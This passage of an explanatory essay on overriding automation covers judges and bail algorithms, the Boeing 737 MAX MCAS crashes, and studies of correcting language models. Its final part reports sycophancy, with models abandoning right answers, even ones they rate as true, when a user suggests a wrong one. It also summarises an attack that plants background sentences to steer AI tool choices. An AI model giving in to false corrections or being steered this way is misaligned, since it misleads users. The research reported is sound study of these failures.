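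Both groups of judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, and they did so for defendants who looked similar on the information the algorithm used. Experience, political affiliation and a law degree did not predict which group a judge was in. Former police officers were less likely to be in the high-skill group.

High-skill and low-skill judges seem to differ mainly in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. The researchers built a model for each group that predicted the judges' decisions from the algorithm's inputs alone. The two models would have produced nearly the same misconduct rates. Whatever else the judges considered helped the high-skill group do better than its model and misled the low-skill group into doing worse.

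Low-skill judges were more reluctant to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact was a strong sign of risk. They also overreacted to shocking cases. After handling the case of someone arrested for a homicide or similar crime while awaiting trial, low-skill judges released other defendants at a rate 5.6 percentage points lower over their next four shifts, while high-skill judges' release rate hardly changed. Among the 28 judges who answered a survey, low-skill judges put more weight on race, and high-skill judges put more on mental health, drug problems and what the defendant could afford.

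The high-skill judges also ordered drug and alcohol conditions and pretrial supervision more often. If these measures prevent misconduct, some of the judges' advantage came from the measures rather than from better choices about whom to release. That would still be a good reason to keep the judges, but it would not show that they predict better than the algorithm.

### A randomised trial in Dane County

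In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) tested whether seeing a recommendation improves a judge's decisions. They randomly chose the hearings in which the judge received the Public Safety Assessment. Their analysis covers 1,891 first arrests, about 40% of the cases in the trial, so the results are interim.

In the trial, a decision counts as wrong if the judge demands cash bail from someone who would have behaved well on a signature bond, or gives a signature bond to someone who then misbehaves. Errors of the first kind can't be counted directly because of selective labels, but randomisation makes it possible to measure how the assessment changes their number. Suppose each half of the trial has 1,000 defendants, and the same unknown number in each half would behave well on a signature bond. If the judge gives signature bonds to 560 of these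 people with the assessment and 550 without it, she must have demanded unnecessary bail from ten fewer people with it, whatever the unknown number is.

The assessment made little difference. The judge agreed with the recommendation 5.6 percentage points more often after seeing it (standard error 2.0), but her error rate did not change significantly, whether measured by missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes. She also did not get better at choosing which recommendations to override. An earlier analysis of the trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), also found little overall effect, but it found tentative signs that the assessment made decisions more lenient for women at every level of risk and stricter for high-risk men. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre (2026) reviews research on risk assessment in criminal justice and concludes that such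 aids have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

In the trial, the judge's decision also differed from the recommendation in 24.5% of cases when she had seen it and in 30.1% when she had not. She would therefore have disagreed with the formula about as often without knowing what it recommended, so much of her override rate was ordinary disagreement.

The formula never decided cases by itself, but Ben-Michael and colleagues calculated a range for how it would have performed. It would have demanded unnecessary bail more often than the judge, especially from non-white defendants. Whether that makes it worse depends on how one weighs unnecessary bail against failing to demand bail from someone who then commits a crime or misses court. For violent crime, the judge clearly does better even if failing to demand bail is almost three times as bad as demanding it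 unnecessarily. For missed court dates, she clearly does better only if unnecessary bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed date. The formula did not clearly do better than the judge at any weighting they tried.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

The algorithm did better than most judges in the mid-Atlantic city, while the judge in Dane County did at least as well as the formula. These findings conflict less than they appear to. The override rates from both places follow, with Dane County's based on the cases in which the judge saw the recommendation.

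| | Mid-Atlantic city | Dane County |
|---|---|---|
| Harsher option | Detention | Cash bail |
| Recommended in | 16% of cases | 35% of cases |
| Imposed in | 17% of cases | 26% of cases |
| Harsh recommendations overridden | 54% | 48% |
| Lenient recommendations overridden | 12% | 11% |

Judges in the two places overrode recommendations at very similar rates, but the studies compared the judges with different benchmarks. Angelova and colleagues set the algorithm to release as many people as each judge did, which tests only how well it ranks people by risk. The Dane County study used the recommendations as given, which were harsher than the judge's decisions. A score can rank people better than a judge does even if the recommendation attached to it is too severe. In that case it would make sense for judges to follow the ranking and change the cut-off, but neither study tested this.

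### Overrides and race in Kentucky

In 2011 Kentucky became one of the first states to require judges to use a risk assessment in pretrial decisions, as The Intercept (2020) reports. The recommendation for lower-risk defendants was no money bail. According to the American Constitution Society (2018), 63% of low- and moderate-risk defendants were released before the change. If judges had followed every recommendation, the figure would have risen to 100%. It rose to 67%, so judges departed from the recommendation in about a third of these cases.

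Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, measured the effect of the recommendation itself. Only defendants below a certain score received it, and only from June 2011, so she could compare cases on either side of the cut-off before and after that date. The recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Albright suggests this is because judges who follow a recommendation get less blame if the defendant commits a crime. Polish job-centre clerks reportedly had a similar motive for accepting the computer's profiles.

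But Albright found that judges departed from lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with the same score. Criminal Legal News describes a 2019 study with the same pattern, in which judges treated moderate-risk defendants as low risk if they were white. That study is probably an earlier paper by Albright, so it should not count as independent confirmation.

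In Allegheny County, by contrast, workers' overrides kept the racial gap smaller than the tool alone would have made it, so human discretion doesn't consistently widen or narrow racial gaps. Even within the mid-Atlantic city, about a third of judges produced smaller racial gaps than the algorithm among defendants who were equally likely to commit misconduct. Judges who were more accurate than the algorithm also tended to be fairer, and there was no sign that judges had to give up accuracy to reduce the gap.

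### Why people override the wrong cases

Laboratory studies avoid the problem of selective labels because researchers know the right answer to every question. In an online prediction task, Sele and Chugunova (2024, *Putting a human in the loop*) had 292 participants choose between a recommendation from an algorithm and one from another participant. Some had to accept their chosen recommendation, while others could adjust it. Participants chose the algorithm 66% of the time, although the human recommendations were equally accurate. Being able to adjust the recommendation raised that share by 7 percentage points.

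Adjusting the recommendations made the final decisions less accurate. Participants made too few changes, and they were less likely to intervene when a recommendation was among the least accurate, where intervening would have helped most. This is consistent with the behavior of the low-skill judges, who overrode as often as their colleagues but chose the wrong cases.

The experiment can't show how common this is among professionals. Sele and Chugunova expect the result to depend on the system's reliability, the person's expertise, and whether the person can see and understand the inputs. Someone doing an online task may lack the kind of reason a judge has to disagree with a score, such as knowing about a defendant's drug treatment.

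*In Search of Verifiability* (2023), a review of experiments on AI advice, found little evidence that explanations help people tell which recommendations are wrong. In some experiments, people given explanations did better than people given only the recommendation. But they may have done better because they followed the AI more often, which raises accuracy whenever the AI is better than they are. Explanations often failed to make people more selective about when to follow the AI, and in many studies they made people less selective. They could also make people more confident without making them more accurate.

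Explanations help mainly when they make an output easier to check, which is particularly hard with bail. A judge who learns that a score is high because of three earlier arrests still can't check whether this defendant will come to court. The mid-Atlantic judges in effect already had an explanation, since their reports listed every factor in the scores and they had been trained in how the scoring worked. Most still did worse than the algorithm. Angelova and colleagues suggest giving judges regular feedback on the defendants they release. This seems more promising, although it wouldn't show how the people they jail would have behaved if released.

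### What if judges have other aims?

A judge might have aims besides preventing missed court dates and arrests. For example, she might release a high-risk defendant because he is caring for a sick child. A study that measures only misconduct would count this deliberate choice as a bad prediction.

The mid-Atlantic study partly answers this objection. The law there allows bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, so a judge with other aims would still fall short of her legal task. The comparison also doesn't penalize a judge for preferring to release more people. To check whether judges were concentrating on the most serious misconduct, Angelova and colleagues weighted each kind by its cost to society, and 91% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. When they repeated the analysis for groups of defendants by race, age, education and severity of charge, at least 74% of judges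 did worse in every group.

These checks would not detect a judge who favours parents of young children if such parents are spread across all the groups. A legal rule also does not show what motivates judges. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote. Their behaviour returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct rates barely changed, so these judges were probably not trying to predict risk better.

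If a judge has aims unrelated to risk, they will pull her results towards those of random release, but not below them. To do worse than random release, she would have to favour riskier people or misjudge who is riskier. The evidence that judges did worse than random release is weak, so aims unrelated to risk could account for much of the gap.

In Dane County, the judge presumably had the same aims whether or not she saw the assessment, so her aims should not distort the comparison between the two halves of the trial. Readers can also choose their own weights for the two kinds of error. But the study defines an error only by what the defendant would do on a signature bond. It does not count a job lost because the defendant was in jail, or measure whether cash bail would have prevented the misconduct. The assessment could have helped or harmed in these respects without affecting the results.

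The objection applies most strongly to the Kentucky comparison. Two defendants with the same score can differ in ways that a judge sees and the score leaves out, so unequal treatment at equal scores does not by itself prove prejudice. But the score cannot account for the difference in treatment, so any justification must come from something else the judge knew. Sele and Chugunova's experiment largely avoids this problem because participants were making predictions and did not have to consider a defendant's welfare.

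The objection would be stronger at sentencing, where judges may lawfully pursue several aims. Angelova and colleagues point out that risk scores often cover only some of those aims, which makes it hard to tell whether a judge who overrides a score has made a mistake.

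## The Boeing 737 MAX: pilots' corrections that the software reversed

Software that is still running can undo a pilot's override within seconds, as happened on two Boeing 737 MAX flights. Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the sea off Indonesia in October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed south-east of Addis Ababa in March 2019, killing all 157. On both flights, a false sensor reading caused a program called MCAS to push the nose down, and after the pilots countered it, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

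### How MCAS worked

The 737 MAX has larger engines than the model before it, and Boeing mounted them higher and farther forward. The US aviation regulator, the FAA (2020), explains in its review of the aircraft that the engines' size and position made the control column feel lighter than the rules allow in some unusual conditions, such as near a stall. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, to make the column feel heavier.

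MCAS did this by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Pilots call this trimming. The control column moves the elevators, hinged panels on the stabiliser, but these cannot make up for a stabiliser that is tilted too far.

KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the official Indonesian report on the Lion Air crash, describes how the original software worked:

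1. MCAS could run only when a pilot was flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted.
2. It read the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air, from one of the aircraft's two sensors.
3. If that angle was above a threshold, MCAS tilted the stabiliser to push the nose down.
4. A pilot could stop or reverse the movement with an electric trim switch on the control wheel.
5. Using the switch also reset MCAS. If the sensor still showed a high angle five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down again.

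Boeing had assumed that pilots would use the switch to bring the aircraft fully back into balance. But a press of any length reset the software, and each new command moved the stabiliser further from its current position. If a pilot pressed too briefly, the next command therefore started with the aircraft further out of balance than the previous one had.

Pulling back on the column did not stop MCAS either. On earlier 737s, doing so blocks nose-down trim. MCAS had to be able to trim the nose down while a pilot was pulling back, so Boeing disabled the block whenever MCAS was active.

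### Twenty-six commands in six and a half minutes

The day before the Lion Air crash, engineers replaced the aircraft's left angle-of-attack sensor. The replacement read 21 degrees too high because a workshop had miscalibrated it during an earlier repair. As the aircraft took off at 6:20 a.m. local time, the captain's column began to shake, the warning for a stall. The two pilots' displays also showed different speeds and altitudes.

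MCAS first ran at 6:22:33, when the flaps were fully in, and pushed the nose down for about ten seconds. The captain then asked for the flaps to go out again. This disabled MCAS for more than two and a half minutes, although neither pilot could have known why. At 6:25:27 the flaps were fully in again, and MCAS restarted at once.

From then until the crash, the flight recorder logged at least 26 automatic nose-down commands and at least 34 nose-up inputs from the pilots. The captain responded to the first 21 commands before he asked the first officer to take over at 6:30:48. The table gives some of the exchanges. On the trim scale, zero is fully nose-down, and the captain could hold his altitude as long as he kept the trim above about 5.

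| MCAS started | Pilot flying | Nose-down command | Pilot's nose-up response | Trim afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6:25:40 | Captain | 6 seconds | 8 seconds | 6.3 |
| 6:29:38 | Captain | 4 seconds | 7 seconds | 5.6 |
| 6:30:18 | Captain | 6 seconds | 9 seconds | 5.5 |
| 6:31:00 | First officer | 8 seconds | 1 second | 3.5 |
| 6:31:15 | First officer | 3 seconds | 5 seconds | 3.4 |
| 6:31:27 | First officer | 8 seconds | 2 seconds | 1.3 |

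MCAS also moved the stabiliser faster than the pilots could. With the flaps retracted, their switch ran the motor at its lower speed, while MCAS used the higher one. In the first exchange in the table, MCAS moved the trim down by about 1.5 units in six seconds, and the captain needed eight seconds to move it back by 1.6. At those rates, a pilot had to press the switch for about a quarter longer than MCAS had run to undo its movement. In the last minute, before its final activation, MCAS ran for 23 seconds, and the first officer trimmed the other way for about ten.

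The captain had not told the first officer how much trimming the aircraft needed. The first officer pulled on the column with up to 103 pounds of force (about 46 kg), but the aircraft kept descending. By 6:31:46 it was losing more than 10,000 feet a minute. The recording ended eight seconds later, just after MCAS had started again.

KNKT suggests that the captain's training or experience had taught him to keep trimming, and that the first officer's had not. That difference explains why control was lost after the handover. But even the captain was only counteracting the software's commands. Each press of the switch replaced the software's command with his own and took effect, but the correction did not last, and it did not make the software's next command any less likely.

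### Why one crew cut the power and the next did not

Either of the two cut-out switches behind the thrust levers could have stopped MCAS by cutting power to the stabiliser's motor. With the power cut, the pilots can move the stabiliser only by hand, using a wheel beside their seats.

Another crew had used these switches the previous evening, when the same aircraft flew from Denpasar to Jakarta with the same faulty sensor. After three automatic nose-down movements, the first officer said the column was too heavy to hold back. The captain concluded that the aircraft had a "runaway stabiliser", one that moves without a pilot's command, and used the switches to cut power to it about eight minutes after departure. A few minutes later he restored the power, and the nose-down trimming resumed almost immediately. He cut the power again, and the crew trimmed the aircraft with the hand wheel for the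 rest of the flight.

That crew had some advantages. An engineer had told the captain about the new sensor. The captain found early that his own instruments were wrong, and had already given control to the first officer. A third pilot in the cockpit noticed the aircraft diving while the captain was reaching for the handbook.

On flight 610, the first officer spent much of the time looking for and reading the checklist for unreliable airspeed. The pilots could not finish it, because one step requires the aircraft to be steady and in trim. After they reported a flight-control problem, air traffic controllers also gave them eight heading changes. The pilots never identified a runaway stabiliser. The fault may have been harder to recognise because the stabiliser responded normally whenever the captain pressed the trim switch.

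The pilots also lacked information that would have helped:

- Neither their manuals nor their training mentioned MCAS.
- They had no alert to tell them that the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. Boeing had meant the alert to be standard, but the software activated it only for airlines that bought an optional display, which Lion Air had not. Boeing discovered the mistake in 2017, decided that it did not affect safety and planned to correct it in 2020.
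- The previous captain reported the disagreeing speeds and altitudes, but not the shaking column or his use of the cut-out switches. After landing, the switches were back in their normal position.

The previous crew's override therefore lasted for the rest of their flight but left no record that could have warned the next pilots. The maintenance log did contain other faults, but the crew of flight 610 did not discuss them.

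### Ethiopian 302: cutting the power was not enough

The Ethiopian pilots had more guidance than the Lion Air pilots. Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive with a revised procedure for a runaway stabiliser, which Ethiopian Airlines sent to its pilots electronically. According to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*, regulators did not require formal training, and French investigators suggested that the airline did little beyond distributing the text.

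According to KNKT's summary of the Ethiopian investigators' first findings, the left sensor showed an angle of 74.5 degrees shortly after take-off, while the right one showed 15.3. MCAS sent four nose-down commands, and the pilots countered with electric trim and then used the cut-out switches. Only three of the commands moved the stabiliser, presumably because the motor had no power when the other was sent. The switches had disengaged MCAS, but the stabiliser was still tilted nose-down, and the pilots found that manual trim was not working.

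The likely reason is the load on the stabiliser. Turning the wheel moves the stabiliser against air pressure, which increases with speed, and pulling hard on the column to keep the nose up adds to the load. The pilots had left the engines at take-off or climb power, so the aircraft was flying very fast. However, AVweb's *Report At Odds With Claim That Ethiopian Pilots Followed Boeing Guidance (Updated)* points out that the preliminary report did not establish whether speed had prevented them from trimming or they did not know how to use the wheel.

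The FAA later required Boeing to calculate the forces and to measure how hard pilots could turn a mock-up of the wheel. Boeing showed that the system met the rules up to the aircraft's maximum operating speeds. That result does not show what a crew could do at higher speeds.

The pilots eventually restored the electric power, which AVweb describes as a departure from Boeing's checklist. MCAS then trimmed the aircraft almost fully nose-down. The decision looks less strange given that the motor was the quickest way to move the stabiliser. MCAS used the same motor, and the cut-out switches could not disable MCAS without also disabling the pilots' electric trim. A crew that could not turn the wheel had to either leave the stabiliser where it was or restore the power and risk MCAS moving it again.

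Investigators still disagree about how much the pilots' actions mattered. Ethiopia's final report, reproduced in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*, identifies MCAS's repeated nose-down inputs as the probable cause and describes the activation as "unrecoverable". The US National Transportation Safety Board wanted more attention to human performance and published its comments itself after Ethiopia left them out of the report (NTSB, 2022). According to AirlineGeeks' *Ethiopia Releases Final Boeing 737 MAX Accident Report, U.S. Authorities Question Report*, the American view is that the pilots could have kept control if they had reduced thrust and used the electric trim properly.

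Both sides may be partly right. The crew from Denpasar survived the same kind of fault, so recovery was possible. But SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* describes how opposing MCAS became steadily harder on flight 302 and finally impossible. If so, the right action would have worked early in the flight and failed later.

### Interrupting, disengaging and recovering

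An override *interrupts* automation if it stops the current action, and *disengages* it if it also prevents that action from starting again. It leaves the person *able to recover* if she can still undo the effects so far. Undoing those effects is also a problem for anyone who stops a software agent halfway through a task. The pilots' controls differed in all three respects.

| Control | Interrupted MCAS? | Disengaged it? | Left the pilots able to recover? |
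|---|---|---|---|
| Pulling back the column | No | No | Only while the stabiliser was not tilted too far |
| Electric trim switch | Yes | No, it could restart after five seconds | Yes, if they pressed for long enough each time |
| Cut-out switches | Yes | Yes, until someone restored the power | Only if they could turn the wheel |
| Extending the flaps | Yes | Yes, until the flaps were in again | Yes, because the electric trim still worked |

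Extending the flaps had the best combination of effects, but it was not a practical remedy. Pilots may extend them only below a certain speed, and the Lion Air crew did not know that the flaps were related to the problem. The crew retracted the flaps again without any recorded discussion.

A crew could use the electric trim switch to bring the stabiliser back into balance, then use the cut-out switches to stop the software from moving it again. They had to trim first because the cut-out switches also disabled electric trim. This would work if the pilots recognised the fault, knew the right order and had time to follow it.

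### What the redesign changed

The FAA grounded the 737 MAX three days after the Ethiopian crash and cleared it to fly again in November 2020, once operators had made the required changes. The software now compares the readings from both angle-of-attack sensors, and MCAS does not activate if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. A single bad sensor should therefore no longer activate MCAS, which makes pilots less likely to need to override it, although the change did not improve any of the controls they would use to do so.

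MCAS can also activate only once each time the angle of attack becomes high. Using the trim switch no longer resets it, and it cannot run again until the angle has returned to a low value. The switch now interrupts MCAS and, in effect, disengages it for the rest of the event, so a pilot's nose-up correction lasts.

MCAS must now stop before the stabiliser moves too far for the elevators to compensate. Boeing says pilots can override MCAS within this limit by using the control column. Pulling back on the column, which failed on both flights, should therefore be enough to control the aircraft even if MCAS activates wrongly.

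To catch faults in the flight computers themselves, the two computers now also check each other's trim commands and can stop wrong ones without waiting for a pilot to act. Other changes help pilots notice a fault and choose the right response. Boeing made the sensor alert work on every aircraft and added or revised eight emergency procedures, and the FAA required US airline pilots to complete special training before flying the 737 MAX again.

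The evidence that the new design works comes from analysis, flight tests and simulator sessions, some of them with airline crews. The FAA's assurance deserves some caution because it had approved the original aircraft, whose MCAS design and certification KNKT judged inadequate. However, it also asked a panel of experts who had not worked on the first approval to review the changes. Simulators are better at testing whether a control has enough power than at reproducing the surprise of a real failure, but the most important changes depend least on how pilots react. The FAA added a requirement that, after any foreseeable failure of the stabiliser system, safe flight must not depend on how quickly the crew carries out an emergency procedure.

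## Telling a language model that its answer is wrong

A user who corrects a chatbot only adds text to the model's context, which is all the input the model has when it answers. The model then generates a new answer, which may repeat the old one. By contrast, a pilot's trim switch moved the stabiliser regardless of what MCAS had calculated. Even if the chatbot's answer changes, it may not be better, because the user is sometimes wrong.

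### Ten rounds of hints

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FEEDBACK FRICTION*, tested correction under better conditions than most users could provide. One language model, the solver, answered a question. If its answer was wrong, it received feedback and tried again, for up to ten rounds, and it could see its earlier attempts and the feedback on them. The questions came from standard tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge, and from five-digit multiplication problems. The solvers date from early 2025 and included Claude 3.7 and Meta's Llama 4 models, so this early study does not show the current state of the research.

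The feedback came in three grades:

- a bare statement that the answer was wrong
- an explanation that the solver model wrote for itself, with the right answer supplied for that purpose
- an explanation that a separate, strong model wrote from the same material

The model that wrote the explanation also had a worked solution if the test included one. It could point out the faulty step and describe how to proceed, but it was not allowed to reveal the answer. If it did, a filter masked the answer, including the letter of the right option and every accepted version of a trivia answer. In the five-digit multiplications, the filter also masked the partial products, because the solver could otherwise have simply added them up.

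The solvers improved over the rounds and then levelled off. Jiang and colleagues compared them with a target accuracy, the score a solver would reach if it fully used the feedback. The best models stayed 15–25% below the target on AIME, an American school mathematics competition, and 3–8% below it on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

The GPQA shortfall is smaller but in one way stranger, because each question has only four options. A solver that never repeated a rejected option would reach the right one by its fourth attempt. If a question was still unsolved after ten rounds, the solver had almost certainly repeated a rejected option.

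Some of the feedback was bad. On one insurance-law question, the feedback model had been given the correct answer but still gave advice that led away from it. To find out how common this was, the researchers had OpenAI's o4-mini classify Claude 3.7's remaining errors. It attributed 25–31% of the errors on two tests, MMLU Pro and TriviaQA, to faulty feedback, and most of the rest to "feedback resistance", meaning that the solver did not follow sound feedback. Across all four tests they classified, resistance accounted for 63–100% of the errors. Two people who checked samples agreed with o4-mini 96% of the time.

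"Resistance" may be too strong a word for some of these cases, because it covers both solvers that could have followed good advice but did not and solvers that could not carry out the long calculation the advice was about. The 100% figures also rest on few errors, since AIME has only 30 problems a year.

Repeating earlier answers seems to be part of the problem, because blocking it helped. The researchers first made the Llama 4 solvers' answers more random with each round, but this helped little. They then had each solver generate 25 answers, threw out those it had already tried, and picked one of the others. Accuracy rose clearly but remained below the target.

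It is less clear why solvers go back to rejected answers. Neither the subject's familiarity (measured by Wikipedia page views) nor the length of the calculation predicted which errors would survive. Different models mostly failed on different questions, so a shared set of impossible questions can't explain the result. The researchers first measured a solver's confidence by the average probability of the words in its answer, and found no consistent link with resistance to correction. The published paper uses semantic entropy, which measures how much a solver's answers vary in meaning across repeated attempts at the same question. By that measure, high-confidence answers are the ones that resist correction.

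### Newer models and planted errors

A year later, feedback looked much more useful. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) took 500 good responses to difficult requests, mostly about programming and mathematics. They had a model make four damaged versions of each response, each with one small error planted in a different way, for example by swapping a name or reversing a condition. Google's Gemini 3 Flash and the much smaller Qwen3-8B then revised the 2,000 damaged responses. The table shows how often the revision fixed the planted error.

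| What the model received | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Only a request to improve the response | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| A statement that something was wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| A description of the problem | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| Instructions for fixing it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

The paper's figures for the small model are inconsistent. Its running text gives 77.9% with full instructions and 42.7% without feedback, but the benefit is large either way. Full instructions removed about two-thirds of the errors that Gemini would otherwise have left. The two weaker kinds of feedback were tested on fewer responses, 400 each, so the 3.4-point gain from telling Gemini that something was wrong could be partly due to chance.

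Don-Yehiya and colleagues also extracted 1,000 complaints from real conversations with chatbots. They kept only feedback that would apply to anyone who asked the same question. For instance, they excluded feedback from a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then wants it vegan, because the user has changed the request. According to a model acting as judge, Gemini resolved 89% of the complaints with the user's feedback and 70% without it, while Qwen resolved 53% with it and 26% without it.

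These figures deserve much less trust than those for planted errors. The researchers compared the judge's verdicts with a person's, using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Kappa was 0.81 for the planted errors but only 0.24 for the real complaints. Real users often say that something is wrong without saying what would be right, which gives the judge little information on which to base a verdict. The direction of the result is plausible, since it matches the experiment with planted errors, but the size of the gain is uncertain.

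Automatic judges also had trouble recognising successful corrections. The researchers selected cases in which only the revision made with feedback had fixed the planted error, and asked a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which revision was better. For Gemini 3 Flash's revisions, the judge chose the fixed version just 54.6% of the time. Developers who rely on such judges could wrongly conclude that user feedback is useless.

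The two studies are hard to compare directly because the errors were so different. Jiang and colleagues counted a model's own mistakes, and those left at the end had survived many rounds of feedback. The later study used errors planted in otherwise good responses, and Gemini could usually find them unaided. The later study also used newer models, and its best feedback included how to fix the error, while the earlier study always withheld the answer.

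### Does the correction have to contain the answer?

Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, separated the effect of a user's message from the effect of the answer it contains. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, answered 119 of 200 trivia questions correctly. Tran then replied to the same first answers with different messages.

| Second message | Wrong answers made right (of 81) | Right answers made wrong (of 119) | Accuracy afterwards |
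|---|---|---|---|
| Asks the model to answer again | 0 | 5 | 57.0% |
| Says the answer is wrong, offers no other | 12 | 71 | 30.0% |
| States the right answer | 57 | 10 | 83.0% |
| Says the model is wrong and states the right answer | 65 | 15 | 84.5% |
| States a wrong answer | 1 | 77 | 21.5% |
| Says the model is wrong and states a wrong answer | 0 | 30 | 44.5% |

Almost all of the repairs came from stating the right answer. Also telling the model it was wrong repaired only eight more errors, and telling it so without giving an answer mostly turned right answers into wrong ones. At least 80% of the 15 right answers that appeared to be lost after a true correction are an artefact of the scoring. The result held for 27 everyday rewordings of the messages. In other models and datasets, stating the true answer repaired at least four times as many errors as asking the question again.

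The request to answer again may have been an unfair test, since it included an instruction not to change the answer unless the model was sure it had been wrong. But the neutral prompt "Again, briefly" did little better. With it, the model corrected four wrong answers and replaced 12 correct answers with wrong ones.

Tran found that repeating the request also did little, correcting one of the 81 wrong answers by the third turn and three by the tenth. Starting a new chat corrected none, so the errors did not persist merely because the model's earlier answers were in the chat. When allowed to abstain, the model declined to answer 94% of the questions it had got wrong, but also 62% of those it had got right. Supplying the right answer corrected 75–95% of the errors, depending on the wording, and hedging it with "I think" made little difference.

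In repeat tests with four models, including one with 32 billion parameters, messages that did not supply an answer each repaired less than 15% of persistent errors under the scoring rule Tran had set in advance. The repair rates for messages that did supply the answer are slightly too high, because the rule counted an error as repaired whenever the right answer appeared in the reply, and Mistral-7B sometimes mentioned that answer only to reject it. A closer reading of the replies lowered Mistral's repair rate for a plainly stated answer from 72% to 55%.

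The answer can come from a document instead of a person. Tran also gave the models a sentence retrieved from documents about the question. Sentences containing the answer repaired 67–76% of persistent errors. Sentences without it repaired 2–12% and cut accuracy on questions the models had been getting right from 100% to between 30% and 78%.

So the content of the correction explains much of the difference between the two earlier studies, though probably not all of it. In the planted-error experiment, just saying that something was wrong raised the share of errors that Qwen3-8B fixed by about ten percentage points. A model can find a reversed condition by rereading a program, but rereading can't supply a name it never learned. In Tran's test on school mathematics, where a model can redo the calculation, "Try again" repaired 10% of persistent errors, while giving the right answer repaired 44%.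 All these models were small by 2026 standards and gave short answers without extended reasoning, so larger ones may well correct more errors on their own.

If the user must supply the right answer herself, correcting the model saves her very little work and is close to replacing its answer with her own. A correction can still be useful when one fact affects a long document. But users probably more often only suspect an error, and telling the model so gives them little help.

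### When the user is wrong

The same table shows the opposite failure, sycophancy, which is a language model's tendency to go along with a user's view even when that view is mistaken. When told a wrong answer, Qwen changed 77 of its 119 right answers to wrong ones. Tran reviews earlier research that traces the tendency partly to training on human ratings that reward agreement.

Tran had Qwen judge whether its own latest answer was true, and recorded the probability it gave to "true". When a challenge that proposed a wrong answer led Qwen to abandon a right one, that probability fell by about 0.85 on average. Qwen was giving answers that it rated as almost certainly false, which suggests that the challenge had not simply convinced it. A developer might use such a drop as a warning that the model should have kept its first answer, but the measurement covers only one model and nobody has tested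 it as a safeguard.

Models differ greatly in how easily they change an answer when challenged. Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026), in *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*, gave five models 2,511 solvable arithmetic word problems and then questioned every answer, right or wrong. They used three challenges: "Are you sure?", the same question with the model's answer repeated, and "Shouldn't it be 36?". They chose 36 because it was never the right answer. The ranges below cover all three challenges.

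| Model | Right at first | Right answers lost after a challenge | Wrong answers repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98% | 1.7–2.0% | 12–24% |
| GPT-4o | 97% | 0.5–0.8% | about 5–10% |
| Phi-4 | 97% | 0.3–3.0% | about 5–10% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (70B distilled version) | 95% | 31–43% | 62–70% |
| Mistral-7B | 85% | 8–37% | up to 62% |

DeepSeek has the highest repair rate, but it would still be the worst model to challenge without knowing whether its answer is wrong. Out of 1,000 problems, it gets about 950 right. When asked "Are you sure?", it abandons roughly 410 of those correct answers and repairs at most 35 of the 50 wrong ones. GPT-4o rarely abandons correct answers or repairs wrong ones. The repair rates for the better models are imprecise because those models made few errors. Claude, for example, had only about 50 wrong answers to repair.

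The models were less steady on another 2,600 problems that had no solution, where the right response was to say so. At first, Claude did so for only 42% of them. The two milder challenges led it to withdraw between 34% and 46% of its wrong numerical answers. When the user suggested 36, that rate dropped to 13%, and Claude gave 36 as its answer 1,127 times. A suggested answer seems to have the most influence when the model has no good answer of its own.

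Asking "Are you sure?" is sensible with one model and harmful with another. Lachenmaier and colleagues conclude that each model is unreliable in its own way, and they doubt that ordinary users know enough about the differences to allow for them.

### Context that corrects nothing

A model that changes its answer after a correction may not be responding to the correction, since irrelevant text can also change a system's choice. In *JevOut*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) studied systems that choose from a fixed list of options, such as which software tool to use next. They searched for background sentences that would move a system to a particular wrong option without changing which option was right. With up to 64 tries per decision, they succeeded for 61–73% of the decisions that each of four systems had first made correctly. Human reviewers judged that about 92% of a sample of the successful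 additions were natural and left the right answer unchanged.

Those rates describe what a determined attacker could achieve, not what happens in ordinary use. A single neutral sentence, written without knowledge of the wrong option, moved 2–8% of decisions to that option. The figure omits moves to other wrong options, so it understates how often harmless text changes a decision. Anyone testing corrections should also send messages of similar length that correct nothing, and count only how much more often the corrections change the decision.

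### Selectivity

To respond reliably to corrections, a model must change its output when the correction is true and keep it when the correction is false. A high acceptance rate alone can't show this, because a model that agreed with everything would also accept every true correction. Jiang and colleagues gave feedback only on wrong answers, and Don-Yehiya and colleagues damaged every response before revising it. Both studies therefore measure how open models are to correction, but not how well they resist a mistaken one.

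The break-even condition for overrides can include both sides. As before, *e* is the share of outputs that are wrong. Let *u* be the share of wrong answers that the user challenges, and *v* the share of right answers that she challenges. Let *g* be the share of challenged wrong answers that the model makes right, and *b* the share of challenged right answers that it makes wrong. Accuracy rises when

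(u / v) × (g / b) > (1 − e) / e

The first ratio measures the user's selectivity and the second measures the model's. Because the two are multiplied, high selectivity in either can make up for low selectivity in the other.

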